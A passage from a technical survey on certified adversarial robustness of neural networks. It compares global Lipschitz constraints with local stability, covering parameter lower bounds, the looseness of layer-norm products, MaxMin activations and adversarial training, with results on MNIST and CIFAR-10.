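A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump from one cell's number to the next. In the middle range of $\rho$, some balls overlap the thin strips where the approximation is wrong, so the theorem for this range allows errors on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate because an attacker could search for those inputs. Adding discontinuous threshold units to the network would remove the errors.

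For larger $\rho$, the projection must keep more dimensions, in proportion to $\rho^2d$. A layer of that width has about $\rho^4d^2$ weights, and the whole network has about $n\rho^4d^2$.

The grid networks are flat on the balls and nearly jump at the walls between cells, like the steep tanh curve on the line. If stability around the training points needs fewer parameters than smoothness everywhere, networks of this kind are the natural candidates for achieving that reduction.

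### How many parameters stability requires

Kim and colleagues also prove that a network able to do this for every dataset must have at least on the order of

$$\big(\rho^2\min\{n,d\}+1\big)\,d+\min\!\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\right\}\sqrt n$$

parameters. The part with $\rho^2$ reflects the width of the first hidden layer, which for some datasets must be at least $\rho^2\min\{n-1,d\}$.

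The proof for $n=d+1$ gives the origin one label and the $d$ points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes the other. A first layer of $m$ neurons computes $m$ weighted sums of the input, so its output stays the same when the input moves within some subspace of dimension at least $d-m$. At least one of the axis points lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the subspace through the origin. If $\sqrt{m/d}$ were smaller than $\rho$, the ball around that axis point would contain an input with the same first-layer output as the origin. The network would then give both the same output, but they need different labels. So $m$ must be at least $\rho^2d$.

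The part with $\sqrt n$ comes from the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The balls around a pair of training points can cover many other points, and moving the pair changes their labels. Kim and colleagues use this to show that if a class can robustly memorize any $n$ points, its VC dimension is of order at least $n/(1-\rho^2)$, for ratios $\rho$ up to $\sqrt{1-1/d}$. ReLU networks with $p$ parameters have a VC dimension of order at most $p^2$, so $p$ must be of order at least $\sqrt{n/(1-\rho^2)}$.

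These lower bounds also apply to globally constrained networks, because a global certificate of radius $\mu$ means that the prediction is constant within $\mu$ of each training point. Smoothness everywhere therefore takes at least as many parameters as stability around the training points.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied how wide a ReLU network of any depth must be to memorize data robustly. Here the radius is measured as a fraction of the smallest distance between classes. A network of width $k<d$ can robustly memorize every dataset if the radius is below about $n^{-2/(k-6)}/\sqrt d$, and fails on some dataset if it is above a constant times $n^{-2/k}$. The width therefore has to grow like $\log n$ to keep the radius fixed as the dataset grows. The network of Vardi and colleagues has width 12, so it can't be robust at a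 fixed radius for large $n$.

This restriction on width is weak at realistic sizes. The constant in the impossibility result is 2416, so with 60,000 points and $\rho=0.2$ the result rules out only widths of 1 and 2. The first-layer bound of Kim and colleagues requires 32 neurons at the same ratio in 784 dimensions.

### Comparing the two at the same radius

If the scores at the training points are $\pm1$, a global certificate of radius $\mu$ requires $L\le1/\mu$. Substituting this into the law of robustness gives

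$$p\gtrsim nd\mu^2.$$

The table compares this number with the bounds for robust memorization. Neither Bubeck and Sellke nor Kim and colleagues make this comparison, which is calculated from their formulas, ignoring all constants and logarithms. The example has 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, as in MNIST. The inputs have about unit length, and the closest differently labelled points are a distance of 1 apart, so $\rho=2\mu$. The local figures include $d$ parameters for the inputs.

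| Radius $\mu$ | Ratio $\rho$ | Necessary for a global bound (law of robustness) | Necessary for local stability | Enough for local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000005 | 0.0000001 | less than 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 47 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 470,000 | 26,000 | 59 million |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.5 million | 390,000 | 15 billion |

The theorems do not show whether smoothness everywhere requires more parameters than local stability. To show that it does, the number required for a global bound would have to exceed the number sufficient for local stability, and in every row it is smaller. At a radius of 0.1, the law gives 470,000 parameters for the global bound, which lies between the 26,000 and 59 million given for local stability.

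Other radii do not change this. With $s=\rho\sqrt d$, the law requires $ns^2/4$ parameters, while local stability needs no more than $n\sqrt s$ up to $s=1/5$ (or $\sqrt n$ at the very smallest ratios) and $ns^4$ above it. The law requires more than is enough for local stability only when $s$ is between $1/5$ and $1/2$, and then by a factor of at most 6.25. The formulas leave out constants, so they cannot establish a gap that small.

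The contrast between $\sqrt n$ and $nd$ comes from comparing the top of the table with a radius even larger than those at the bottom. In the example, the $\sqrt n$ networks tolerate perturbations of about $6\times10^{-8}$. A global certificate of that radius allows a Lipschitz constant of up to 17 million, and the law's lower bound for a model with 1,000 parameters is only about 210, so a model could easily satisfy both conditions.

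### The same law for local stability

We can make a sharper comparison by requiring local stability in the setting of Bubeck and Sellke, with random data and parameters of moderate size. They do not state a result for local stability, but a small change to their proof gives one.

Let $f$ be a classifier chosen before the data are drawn. Let $A_+$ be the set of inputs for which $f$ predicts $+1$ throughout the surrounding ball of radius $\mu$, and let $A_-$ be the corresponding set for $-1$. Any point of $A_+$ is at least $2\mu$ from any point of $A_-$, since otherwise their balls would overlap. The distance to $A_+$, capped at $2\mu$, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equals 0 on $A_+$ and $2\mu$ on $A_-$. Its average differs by at least $\mu$ from its value on one of the two sets, and by isoperimetry that set has a probability of at most about $e^{-d\mu^2}$.

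About half of the training points have to fall in that set if $f$ is to be correct and stable at all of them, which happens with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd\mu^2}$. Adding up over the functions in the model class, as before, gives

$$p\gtrsim nd\mu^2.$$

This is the same requirement as for a global Lipschitz constant of $1/\mu$. The bump functions achieve that constant with about $nd\mu^2$ parameters, so on such data a global bound requires more parameters than stability around the training points by at most constant and logarithmic factors. The argument applies to radii of at least about $\sqrt{(\log n)/d}$, which is 0.12 in the example. At smaller radii, the bump functions need about $n\log n$ parameters, and a model whose parameters have only a few digits each needs about $n$ parameters just to fit $n$ random labels. The two requirements therefore still differ by at most logarithmic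 factors.

Ruiqi Gao and colleagues had already proved a similar result for large radii in 2019. They showed that any class of functions that can robustly fit arbitrary labels on every well-separated set of $n$ inputs has a VC dimension of order at least $nd$. Bubeck and Sellke describe this as a restricted version of their law that requires stability around the points instead of a constant Lipschitz bound.

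Bubeck and Sellke support the law with an experiment that also concerns local stability. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to withstand attacks near the training images. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension of the images is 15 to 150. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the attacks used the maximum norm and the accuracy was measured on test images. Any evidence the experiment gives that robust models have to be large comes from networks that were not trained to be smooth everywhere.

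### Where a gap could still exist

The law concerns random data, while Kim and colleagues guarantee robust memorization for every dataset. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption of isoperimetry and obtain a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution in a bounded space. The factor $d$ disappears because, on general data, the probability that a smooth function deviates from its average need not fall as the dimension grows. At a radius of 0.1, the example then requires 600 parameters instead of 470,000. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, keeps the original rate under a concentration condition weaker than isoperimetry.

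Wu and colleagues' bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$ is weaker than the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because $p$ is the number of parameters, $k$ is the number of neurons, and each neuron has about $d$ parameters. They nevertheless present their bound as confirming the conjecture for two-layer networks with polynomially bounded weights. They also prove a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for models of any size, because exponentially many points in a bounded space crowd together. With 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01, so this second bound has no practical effect here.

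For awkward datasets, one can build a globally smooth classifier by applying the projection of Kim and colleagues, with $m=6.25\rho^2d$ dimensions (or about $\log n$, if that is larger), and then using the distance-based classifier on the projected points. Projecting cannot increase the slope, and the differently labelled points stay far enough apart for the global constant to certify the ratio $\rho$. In the example with $\rho=0.2$, the projection keeps 196 dimensions. Storing the projection and 60,000 projected points takes about 12 million numbers.

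This is less than the 59 million in the table for networks that are only locally stable, though that figure leaves out constants. The distance-based classifier also computes Euclidean distances directly, while a ReLU network can only approximate them, perhaps with many more parameters. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the gap between 26,000 and 59 million comes from the difficulty of proving tight bounds for ReLU networks, and not from local stability requiring many parameters.

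The networks of Kim and colleagues for the smallest ratios have about $\sqrt n$ layers and $\sqrt n$ weights, and each weight needs about $\sqrt n$ bits. That makes about $n$ bits in total, the number needed to store $n$ binary labels. The law hardly restricts such networks, because it assumes that each parameter carries only a logarithmic number of bits and it weakens as depth increases. It is unknown whether equally small networks of this kind could also be smooth everywhere, with the Lipschitz constant that their tiny radius allows.

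Bubeck and Sellke's law is also about regression, because they measure squared error against the values $\pm1$. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a related law for classifiers, which need on the order of $nd$ parameters to combine low training error with high average confidence relative to their Lipschitz constant. Both bounds are for fitting a training set, and robustness on unseen inputs can require many more parameters.

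None of these works proves a direct separation, in which networks of some size can be stable within a given radius of the training points but no network of that size has a global Lipschitz constant small enough to certify that radius. For random data and parameters of moderate magnitude, the argument above limits any separation to constant and logarithmic factors if the architecture can be chosen freely. A larger separation would have to come from very deep networks, very precise weights, or the limits of a particular architecture such as ReLU.

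## How layer-by-layer bounds use up a network's capacity

The parameter counts above concern a network's true Lipschitz constant, but training usually limits the product of the layers' norms. This excludes networks that have a small constant but a large product. If the accurate networks are among them, the loss of capacity comes from limiting the product, not from requiring smoothness.

### Why the product is loose

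In a ReLU network, a unit is on when its input is positive, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Around almost any input $x$, a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$ is linear, with the matrix of slopes

$$J(x)=W_D\,R_{D-1}(x)\,W_{D-1}\cdots R_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where each $R_i(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that $J(x)$ reaches. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and no $R_i(x)$ has a norm above 1, so

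$$L\le\|W_D\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Estimating it takes little enough computation to do at every training step.

In *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify ill-conditioned weight matrices, dead neurons and biases as three causes of looseness in the layer-by-layer bound. A matrix is ill-conditioned if it stretches some directions much more than others. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layers' norms is 100. The researchers prove that, for linear networks that compute the identity, this product is exact only if every layer stretches all directions equally.

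Dead neurons are units that stay off for all relevant inputs. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$ is zero for every $x$ because the outer unit never receives a positive input, but the product of its weight norms is still a million.

Biases affect a network's slope because they determine which units are on together, but the product doesn't depend on them. For example, a network can add $d$ units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_i)$ with alternating signs. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the slope is zero everywhere. If the biases alternate between $1$ and $-1$, the slope reaches $d/2$ in size. The product is $d$ in both cases, and any other bound that doesn't depend on the biases must also be large enough for the worst choice of them.

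Some training methods penalize the product of the layers' norms, and others cap each layer's norm at 1. *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that separate caps are more restrictive, since a limit on the product lets one layer have large weights if another has small ones. In ReLU networks, separate caps do restrict the weights more, but they still allow the same functions. Doubling a layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged, so every network with a product of at most 1 has an equivalent whose layers all have norms of at most 1. The paper reports lower validation errors on Boston house prices with a penalty on the product than with separate penalties. But the norms it lists multiply to about 151 with the product penalty, 183 with separate penalties and 101 with no penalty, so the experiment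 is weak evidence about tight limits.

### The absolute value

The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer has weights $1$ and $-1$, and the second has weights $1$ and $1$. Each layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. To bring both norms down to 1, we have to divide each layer by $\sqrt2$, and the network then computes only $|x|/2$.

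If the product of the layers' norms is 1, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute $c|x|$ only for $c$ up to $1/2$, however many units it has. Such a network computes $\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_ix+b_i)$ plus a constant. Its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, and unit $i$ changes it by $|a_iw_i|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most $\|a\|\,\|w\|$, which is the product of the layers' norms. The slope of $c|x|$ changes by $2c$ at zero, so $2c$ cannot exceed this product.

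For a classifier, this halves the certified radius. If the points $-1$ and $+1$ have a positive label and the point $0$ has a negative one, the function $|x|-\tfrac12$ classifies all three correctly with scores of size $1/2$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certified radius is $1/2$ at each point, which is the best possible for points that are 1 apart. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a product of 1 to reach scores of size $m$ at all three points, its slope must be $-2m$ or lower somewhere to the left of zero and $2m$ or higher somewhere to the right. The slope then changes by at least $4m$, but it can change by at most 1, so $m$ and the certified radius are at most $1/4$.

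MaxMin avoids the loss, since it can represent $|x|$ exactly using two layers of norm 1. The first layer computes $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, which MaxMin sorts into $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$. The second layer, with weights $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, combines these into $|x|$.

A local bound can also be tight for the ReLU version. In the ball of radius 0.5 around $x=1$, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is always off. Without it, both remaining weights are 1, so their product is 1, which matches the true slope. The improvement comes from leaving out the inactive unit, since the true slope has size 1 on both sides of zero and there are no steeper regions to ignore. In a ball that extends across zero, either unit may be on, and the product is 2 again.

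### What ReLU networks lose under a norm limit

Huster, Chiang and Chadha use the absolute value to introduce a more general limit in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018). They measure perturbations in the maximum norm, for which a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For a function on a line, they define the intrinsic variability of its slope as the total amount by which the slope changes, plus the size of the slope at each end. They prove that if the layer norms of a ReLU network of any depth have a product of $k$, this quantity is at most $2k$ along every line through the input space whose direction vector has unit norm.

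For $|x|$ the intrinsic variability is 4, because the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end. The product must therefore be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of $\pm1$ and $n$ corners has an intrinsic variability of $2n+2$, so the product must be at least $n+1$, although the zigzag's true Lipschitz constant is still 1. No network with a finite product can represent a function that oscillates forever, such as $\sin x$, except by approximating it on a bounded interval.

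This limit can be severe for classification. If 12 points lie on a line, spaced 1 apart, with alternating labels, a zigzag function with 10 corners certifies a radius of 0.5 at every point using its true Lipschitz constant. By the theorem, no ReLU network can certify more than $1/22$, or about 0.045, using its norm product.

Huster and colleagues extend their limit to the spectral norm, but the inequality they use fails for some matrices. A column of two ones has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$ and a maximum-norm value of only 1. Depth does in fact help a little with spectral norms. The matrices

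$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac1{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac1{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

all have norm 1, and a ReLU network built from them computes about $0.57|x|$. No depth can raise this above $|x|/\sqrt2$ on the whole line. Far to the right, only first-layer units with positive weights respond to $x$, and far to the left only those with negative weights do. The squares of all these weights add up to at most 1, so on one side they add up to at most $1/2$. The slope there is at most $1/\sqrt2$ after the first layer, and later layers cannot increase it.

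Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that certain networks are linear if their gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. The result applies to networks with any number of inputs and a single output, in which each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation function acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1.

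Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a vector backwards through the network, and no layer can lengthen this vector. The gradient can have length 1 only if the vector keeps its full length at every layer. A ReLU unit that is off sets one of the vector's components to zero, so every unit that affects the output must be on almost everywhere, and a ReLU network whose units are all on is linear.

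The signed distance to a decision boundary, which gives exact certificates, has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere. A norm-limited ReLU network can therefore represent it only if the boundary is a single flat plane. When Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks under tighter limits, the networks kept their slope by keeping most units on, and lost much of their ability to represent nonlinear functions.

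Huster and colleagues found signs of this loss when they trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalized its norm product. The penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates, even on the training images. Adding layers helped only slightly. Yet 95 per cent of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class in the Euclidean norm (4.58 for CIFAR-10), so a function with a small global Lipschitz constant could certify a radius of about 2 for them. Huster and colleagues conclude that the networks were underfitting and needed a more expressive design.

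Weight limits also pushed networks towards simple functions in an early experiment outside robustness. A Wasserstein GAN trains an image generator against a second network, the critic, which has to be 1-Lipschitz over the whole space. The original method clipped every weight to a small interval to try to ensure this. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues trained clipped critics on simple two-dimensional distributions and found that the critics missed much of the structure, a failure they called "capacity underuse". The best critic has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere on the data, and clipped critics learned very simple functions as training pushed them towards the largest slope allowed. The group replaced clipping with a penalty that pulls the gradient norm towards 1 at points between real and generated samples. This removed both the limit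 on the weights and the guarantee over the whole space, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them had wasted capacity.

### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. MaxMin is the version with groups of two. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so backpropagating through it doesn't change the gradient's norm. They also proved that if a network with norm-limited layers has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, one can replace its weight matrices with matrices whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. This is an argument for orthogonal layers, which researchers later combined with MaxMin to improve accuracy.

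Maxima and minima are enough to build any 1-Lipschitz function approximately. McShane's formula writes such a function as a minimum of cones $v_i+\|x-x_i\|$, and a cone is itself a maximum of linear functions:

$$\|x-x_i\|=\max_{\|u\|=1}u\cdot(x-x_i).$$

Finite minima and maxima can approximate the function on a bounded domain as closely as we like, given enough points $x_i$ and directions $u$. Every linear function has a slope of 1, and taking a maximum or minimum never increases the slope. Anil and colleagues prove universality with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem that also relies on maxima and minima.

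The result has a gap for spectral norms. To compare one value with several others, a network has to copy it. A matrix that outputs the same number twice has a norm of 1 under the maximum norm, but its spectral norm is $\sqrt2$. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, describes universality as a conjecture for networks that combine sorting with orthonormal layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) also points out that the proof of Anil and colleagues allows any number of sorting steps, whereas ordinary networks need only two layers to approximate any continuous function.

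ReLU units can also work well if one bounds a larger block as a whole. Consider a residual block, which adds a correction to its own input:

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-2A^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b),\qquad\|A\|\le1.$$

The residual block's matrix of slopes is symmetric with eigenvalues between $-1$ and $1$, so the block is 1-Lipschitz. With $A=-1$ and $b=0$, it computes exactly $|x|$. Adding the norms of its parts would give a Lipschitz bound of $1+2=3$. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) studies networks of such blocks and proves universality for a family with hidden layers only three units wider than the input.

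### Corners cost capacity even with an exact constant

MaxMin networks are still piecewise linear, and Leino shows that this limits their certificates even if their Lipschitz constant is known exactly. For example, the score $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is negative when both coordinates are negative and positive when either is positive, so its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. One MaxMin layer computes this score, and its true Lipschitz constant and norm product are both 1.

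At the point $(a,a)$ with $a>0$, the score certifies a radius of $a$, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, $a\sqrt2$ away. Points at a fixed distance from the corner form an arc, while points with a fixed score form another right angle. When the score is the maximum of $d$ coordinates, the certified radius can be too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

Leino estimates the number of affected points using the cube of width $\epsilon$ opposite the corner. The score cannot certify any point in this cube at radius $\epsilon$, although only the points within $\epsilon$ of the corner are not robust at that radius. Those points fill 79 per cent of the cube in two dimensions. By the same formula, they fill about 0.25 per cent in ten dimensions, so nearly all of the cube is robust but uncertified.

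A local Lipschitz constant would not help here. The slope of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is 1 almost everywhere, so its local Lipschitz constant is also 1 in every ball, however small. The signed distance to the same boundary would certify every robust point exactly using its global constant, so the loss in certification comes from building the score out of linear pieces.

A network with more pieces can round off the corner. Leino generated two-dimensional data at a distance of at least $\epsilon$ from the right-angled boundary, with one class curving around the corner, and trained MaxMin networks on them. Two hidden neurons can represent a boundary that is robust at every data point, but 20 were too few to certify all the points. Only a network with 200 reached nearly 100 per cent certified accuracy. The smaller networks learned a blunter corner, which may help explain why certified networks have low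 clean accuracy.

Leino cautions against extrapolating the hundredfold increase from this toy problem to real ones. A classifier needs rounded corners only near data, which limits the extra capacity required. But training encourages rounding only near the training points, so a network may fail to certify test points near other corners even if its boundary is robust there. Leino suggests smooth activations as a remedy.

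### Training the product to be tight

Kuang and colleagues accept that the product is very loose for arbitrary networks, but argue that training can choose networks for which it is tight. They simply add the product to the training loss:

$$\text{data loss}+\lambda\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_D\|.$$

Their network also replaces each hidden value $z$ with the pair $(\cos z,\sin z)$. The squared slopes of the two functions add up to 1, so unlike a dead ReLU unit, the pair never goes flat. By trigonometric identities, adding a bias is equivalent to changing the next layer's weights, so biases are not a separate source of slack.

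On MNIST, the group compared the product of the layer bounds with the steepest slope they could find between two inputs. That slope is a lower bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant.

| | No penalty | Penalty with $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 187.32 | 5.69 |
| Steepest slope found | 58.99 | 5.18 |
| Product divided by slope | 3.18 | 1.10 |
| Test error | 1.70% | 1.41% |
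| Error under attack of size 0.5 | 13.04% | 4.90% |

With the penalty, the product exceeds the true constant by at most about 10 per cent. The true constant fell at least tenfold, from at least 58.99 to at most 5.69. Most of the 33-fold drop in the product was therefore a real gain in smoothness, and the rest came from a tighter bound.

The group's explanation is that the penalty acts only on the direction each matrix stretches most. Training can increase the stretch in other directions without raising the penalty, which makes the matrices better conditioned. In the penalized network, the measured singular values cluster near the largest one, which fits this explanation. In deeper networks, the penalty mattered more than the choice of activation. The absolute value often gave the tightest bounds and the best fit, and ReLU gave the loosest bounds and the worst fit.

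A tight product does not prove that training achieved it without reducing the network's capacity. A linear network with orthogonal layers has a perfectly tight product and very little capacity. The low test error rules out such a severe loss of capacity on MNIST, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and a limit that does no harm there may increase error on harder images.

### Separating the bound from the region it covers

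To see how much of the cost comes from the calculation alone, one can improve the calculation while still covering the whole space. Huster and colleagues did this with a bound that Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had developed for networks with one hidden layer. It considers both layers together and takes the worst pattern of units that are on:

$$\max_{R}\|W_2RW_1\|,$$

where $R$ ranges over all diagonal matrices of zeros and ones. For the ReLU version of $|x|$, the possible slopes are $1$, $-1$ and $0$, so the bound is exactly 1. On MNIST, training with a computable version of this bound gave better certificates than training with the norm product. Along one line through the input space, the trained function had an intrinsic variability above $2k$ for its bound $k$. No network with a norm product of $k$ could have represented it.

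Even this bound includes patterns that never occur. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ never has a slope above 1, because its two units are never on together, but the bound counts both and gives 2. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) presents another global bound that is provably better than the norm product and works for deeper networks, but it takes a lot of computation when networks are very deep or have many classes.

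The choice of architecture can matter more than how sophisticated the bound is. Kuang and colleagues imposed the same Lipschitz limit on a ReLU network, using semidefinite programming, and on an absolute-value network, using the plain norm product. Semidefinite programming is computationally demanding but usually gives much tighter bounds. Even so, the limit restricted the ReLU network more.

All these gains come from methods that still bound the slope over the whole space, so restricting the region cannot explain them. Estimates by Tsuzuku and colleagues also suggest that the looseness of the bound matters more than the region it covers. On a logarithmic scale, looseness accounts for about 95 per cent of the gap between the certificate from their global bound and the one from the local constant, with or without their training penalty. This share may be too high because they could only estimate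 the true constants, and it describes certified radii, not lost accuracy.

For $|x|$ and the zigzag, the share is 100 per cent, because the true slope is as large near the data as anywhere else. At the corner, the norm product is exact, so the loss there comes from the flat pieces of the score, and a local constant would not reduce it. Most of the demonstrated loss of capacity under global constraints thus comes from the norm product and the activations used with it. Covering the whole space appears to reduce capacity little by comparison, although no one has measured this directly by training the same architecture with exact global and exact local constants.

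## Adversarial training as smoothing near the data

Engineers can also make a network stable near the data without computing any Lipschitz bound. In adversarial training, they attack the network at every training image and adjust its weights to withstand the attack. This doesn't limit the slope away from the training images, so it helps test the objection that global constraints use up capacity where there is no data. If global constraints reduce clean accuracy mainly because they cover the whole input space, adversarially trained networks should lose little. On CIFAR-10 they lose eight to ten percentage points of clean accuracy, and their robust accuracy is roughly half as high on test images as on training images.

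### What the objectives penalize

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, minimizes the worst loss in a ball around each of the $n$ training points:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x'),y_i\big).$$

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split this into a clean loss and a stability penalty with weight $\lambda$:

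$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\Big(\ell\big(f(x'),y_i\big)-\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big)\Big].$$

At $\lambda=1$ the clean losses cancel and the first formula returns. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the clean loss but measures stability by comparing the network's predictions with each other. If $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities that the network assigns to $x$, the loss for one training point is

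$$\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The TRADES penalty does not use the true label, so it favours constant predictions even around images the network misclassifies. Adversarial training penalises only changes that raise the loss.

Both penalties depend on how far the output moves inside a ball, which is related to its slope but not the same. As Wu and colleagues point out, the loss can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times its local Lipschitz constant, so a small local constant guarantees a small penalty. However, the slope can be large even when the penalty is small. For example, a ripple that rises by 0.01 over a distance of 0.0001 has a slope of 100 but barely affects the penalty or the prediction.

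Finding the exact maximum loss over the ball is too hard in practice, so training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. This search can miss the worst point, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness even at the training points.

The slope outside the balls affects neither objective. The two one-dimensional classifiers from earlier, $\tanh(100x)$ and $x$, illustrate this with data points at $-1$ and $+1$ and a radius of 0.5. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, the steep curve has a loss of 0.313 throughout both balls. The straight line has the same loss at the data points, but it rises to 0.474 at the edge of each ball nearest zero. The adversarial training loss is therefore lower for the curve, which has a global Lipschitz constant of 100, than for the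 line, which has a constant of 1. The TRADES objective is also lower for the curve, since its penalty is practically zero for the curve and about 0.026 for the line.

The preference is weak, because a line with a slope of 2 has the same worst-case loss as the steep curve. Adversarial training allows the network's output to change sharply between the classes but does not require it. Penalizing the gradient norm or the curvature at the training points also smooths the network locally and leaves such a change optional.

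### How smooth the trained networks are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues followed their existence theorem for robust classifiers with experiments on how smooth trained networks are. For each test image they searched for the point in the ball that maximizes the ratio of output change to input change, and then averaged over the images:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x_i-x'\|_\infty}.$$

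The search took ten gradient steps, so it can only underestimate each maximum. It also compared only the centre of the ball with other points, whereas the local Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of points in the ball. The result is therefore an average of estimated slopes, not an upper bound.

The table gives this slope for standard training, adversarial training, TRADES with $\beta=6$, and robust self-training, which minimizes a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The attacks use the maximum norm, with a radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet. The accuracy under attack on training images is the test accuracy plus the reported train-test gap.

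| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (test) | Under attack (training images) | Under attack (test images) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust self-training | 83.9% | 85.3% | 41.8% | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 93.5% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
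| Restricted ImageNet | Robust self-training | 91.1% | 87.6% | 81.4% | 394 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 90.3% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 288 |
| Restricted ImageNet | TRADES | 88.9% | 87.4% | 82.1% | 201 |

All three robust methods make the network smoother near images it has not seen: 16 to 33 times smoother on CIFAR-10 and 82 to 160 times smoother on Restricted ImageNet. They also reduce clean accuracy on both datasets. None of them restricts the network far from the data, so constraining the whole space can't have caused this loss. A drop in clean accuracy under a global constraint is therefore weak evidence that global coverage wastes capacity, unless it is larger than the drop from local training at the same level of robustness.

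The estimated slope is a poor guide to robustness when comparing different training methods. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta=1$ gave almost the same slope as a separate method that penalizes the gradient norm, about 28, but accuracy under attack was 43.7 per cent with TRADES and 21.3 per cent with the gradient penalty. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with $\beta=1$ gave a slope of 2,145 and 79.9 per cent accuracy under attack, while the gradient penalty gave a lower slope, 887, but also lower accuracy, 62.1 per cent. One likely reason is that the slope does not take the margin into account, so it depends on the scale of the scores.

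### Large bounds and no certificates

Huang and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds for networks trained with the same methods. They used a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, and a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.141). Their global bound is the product of the layers' norms. Their local bound leaves out the units whose output cannot change within that radius of the input, and they used it to calculate certified accuracy.

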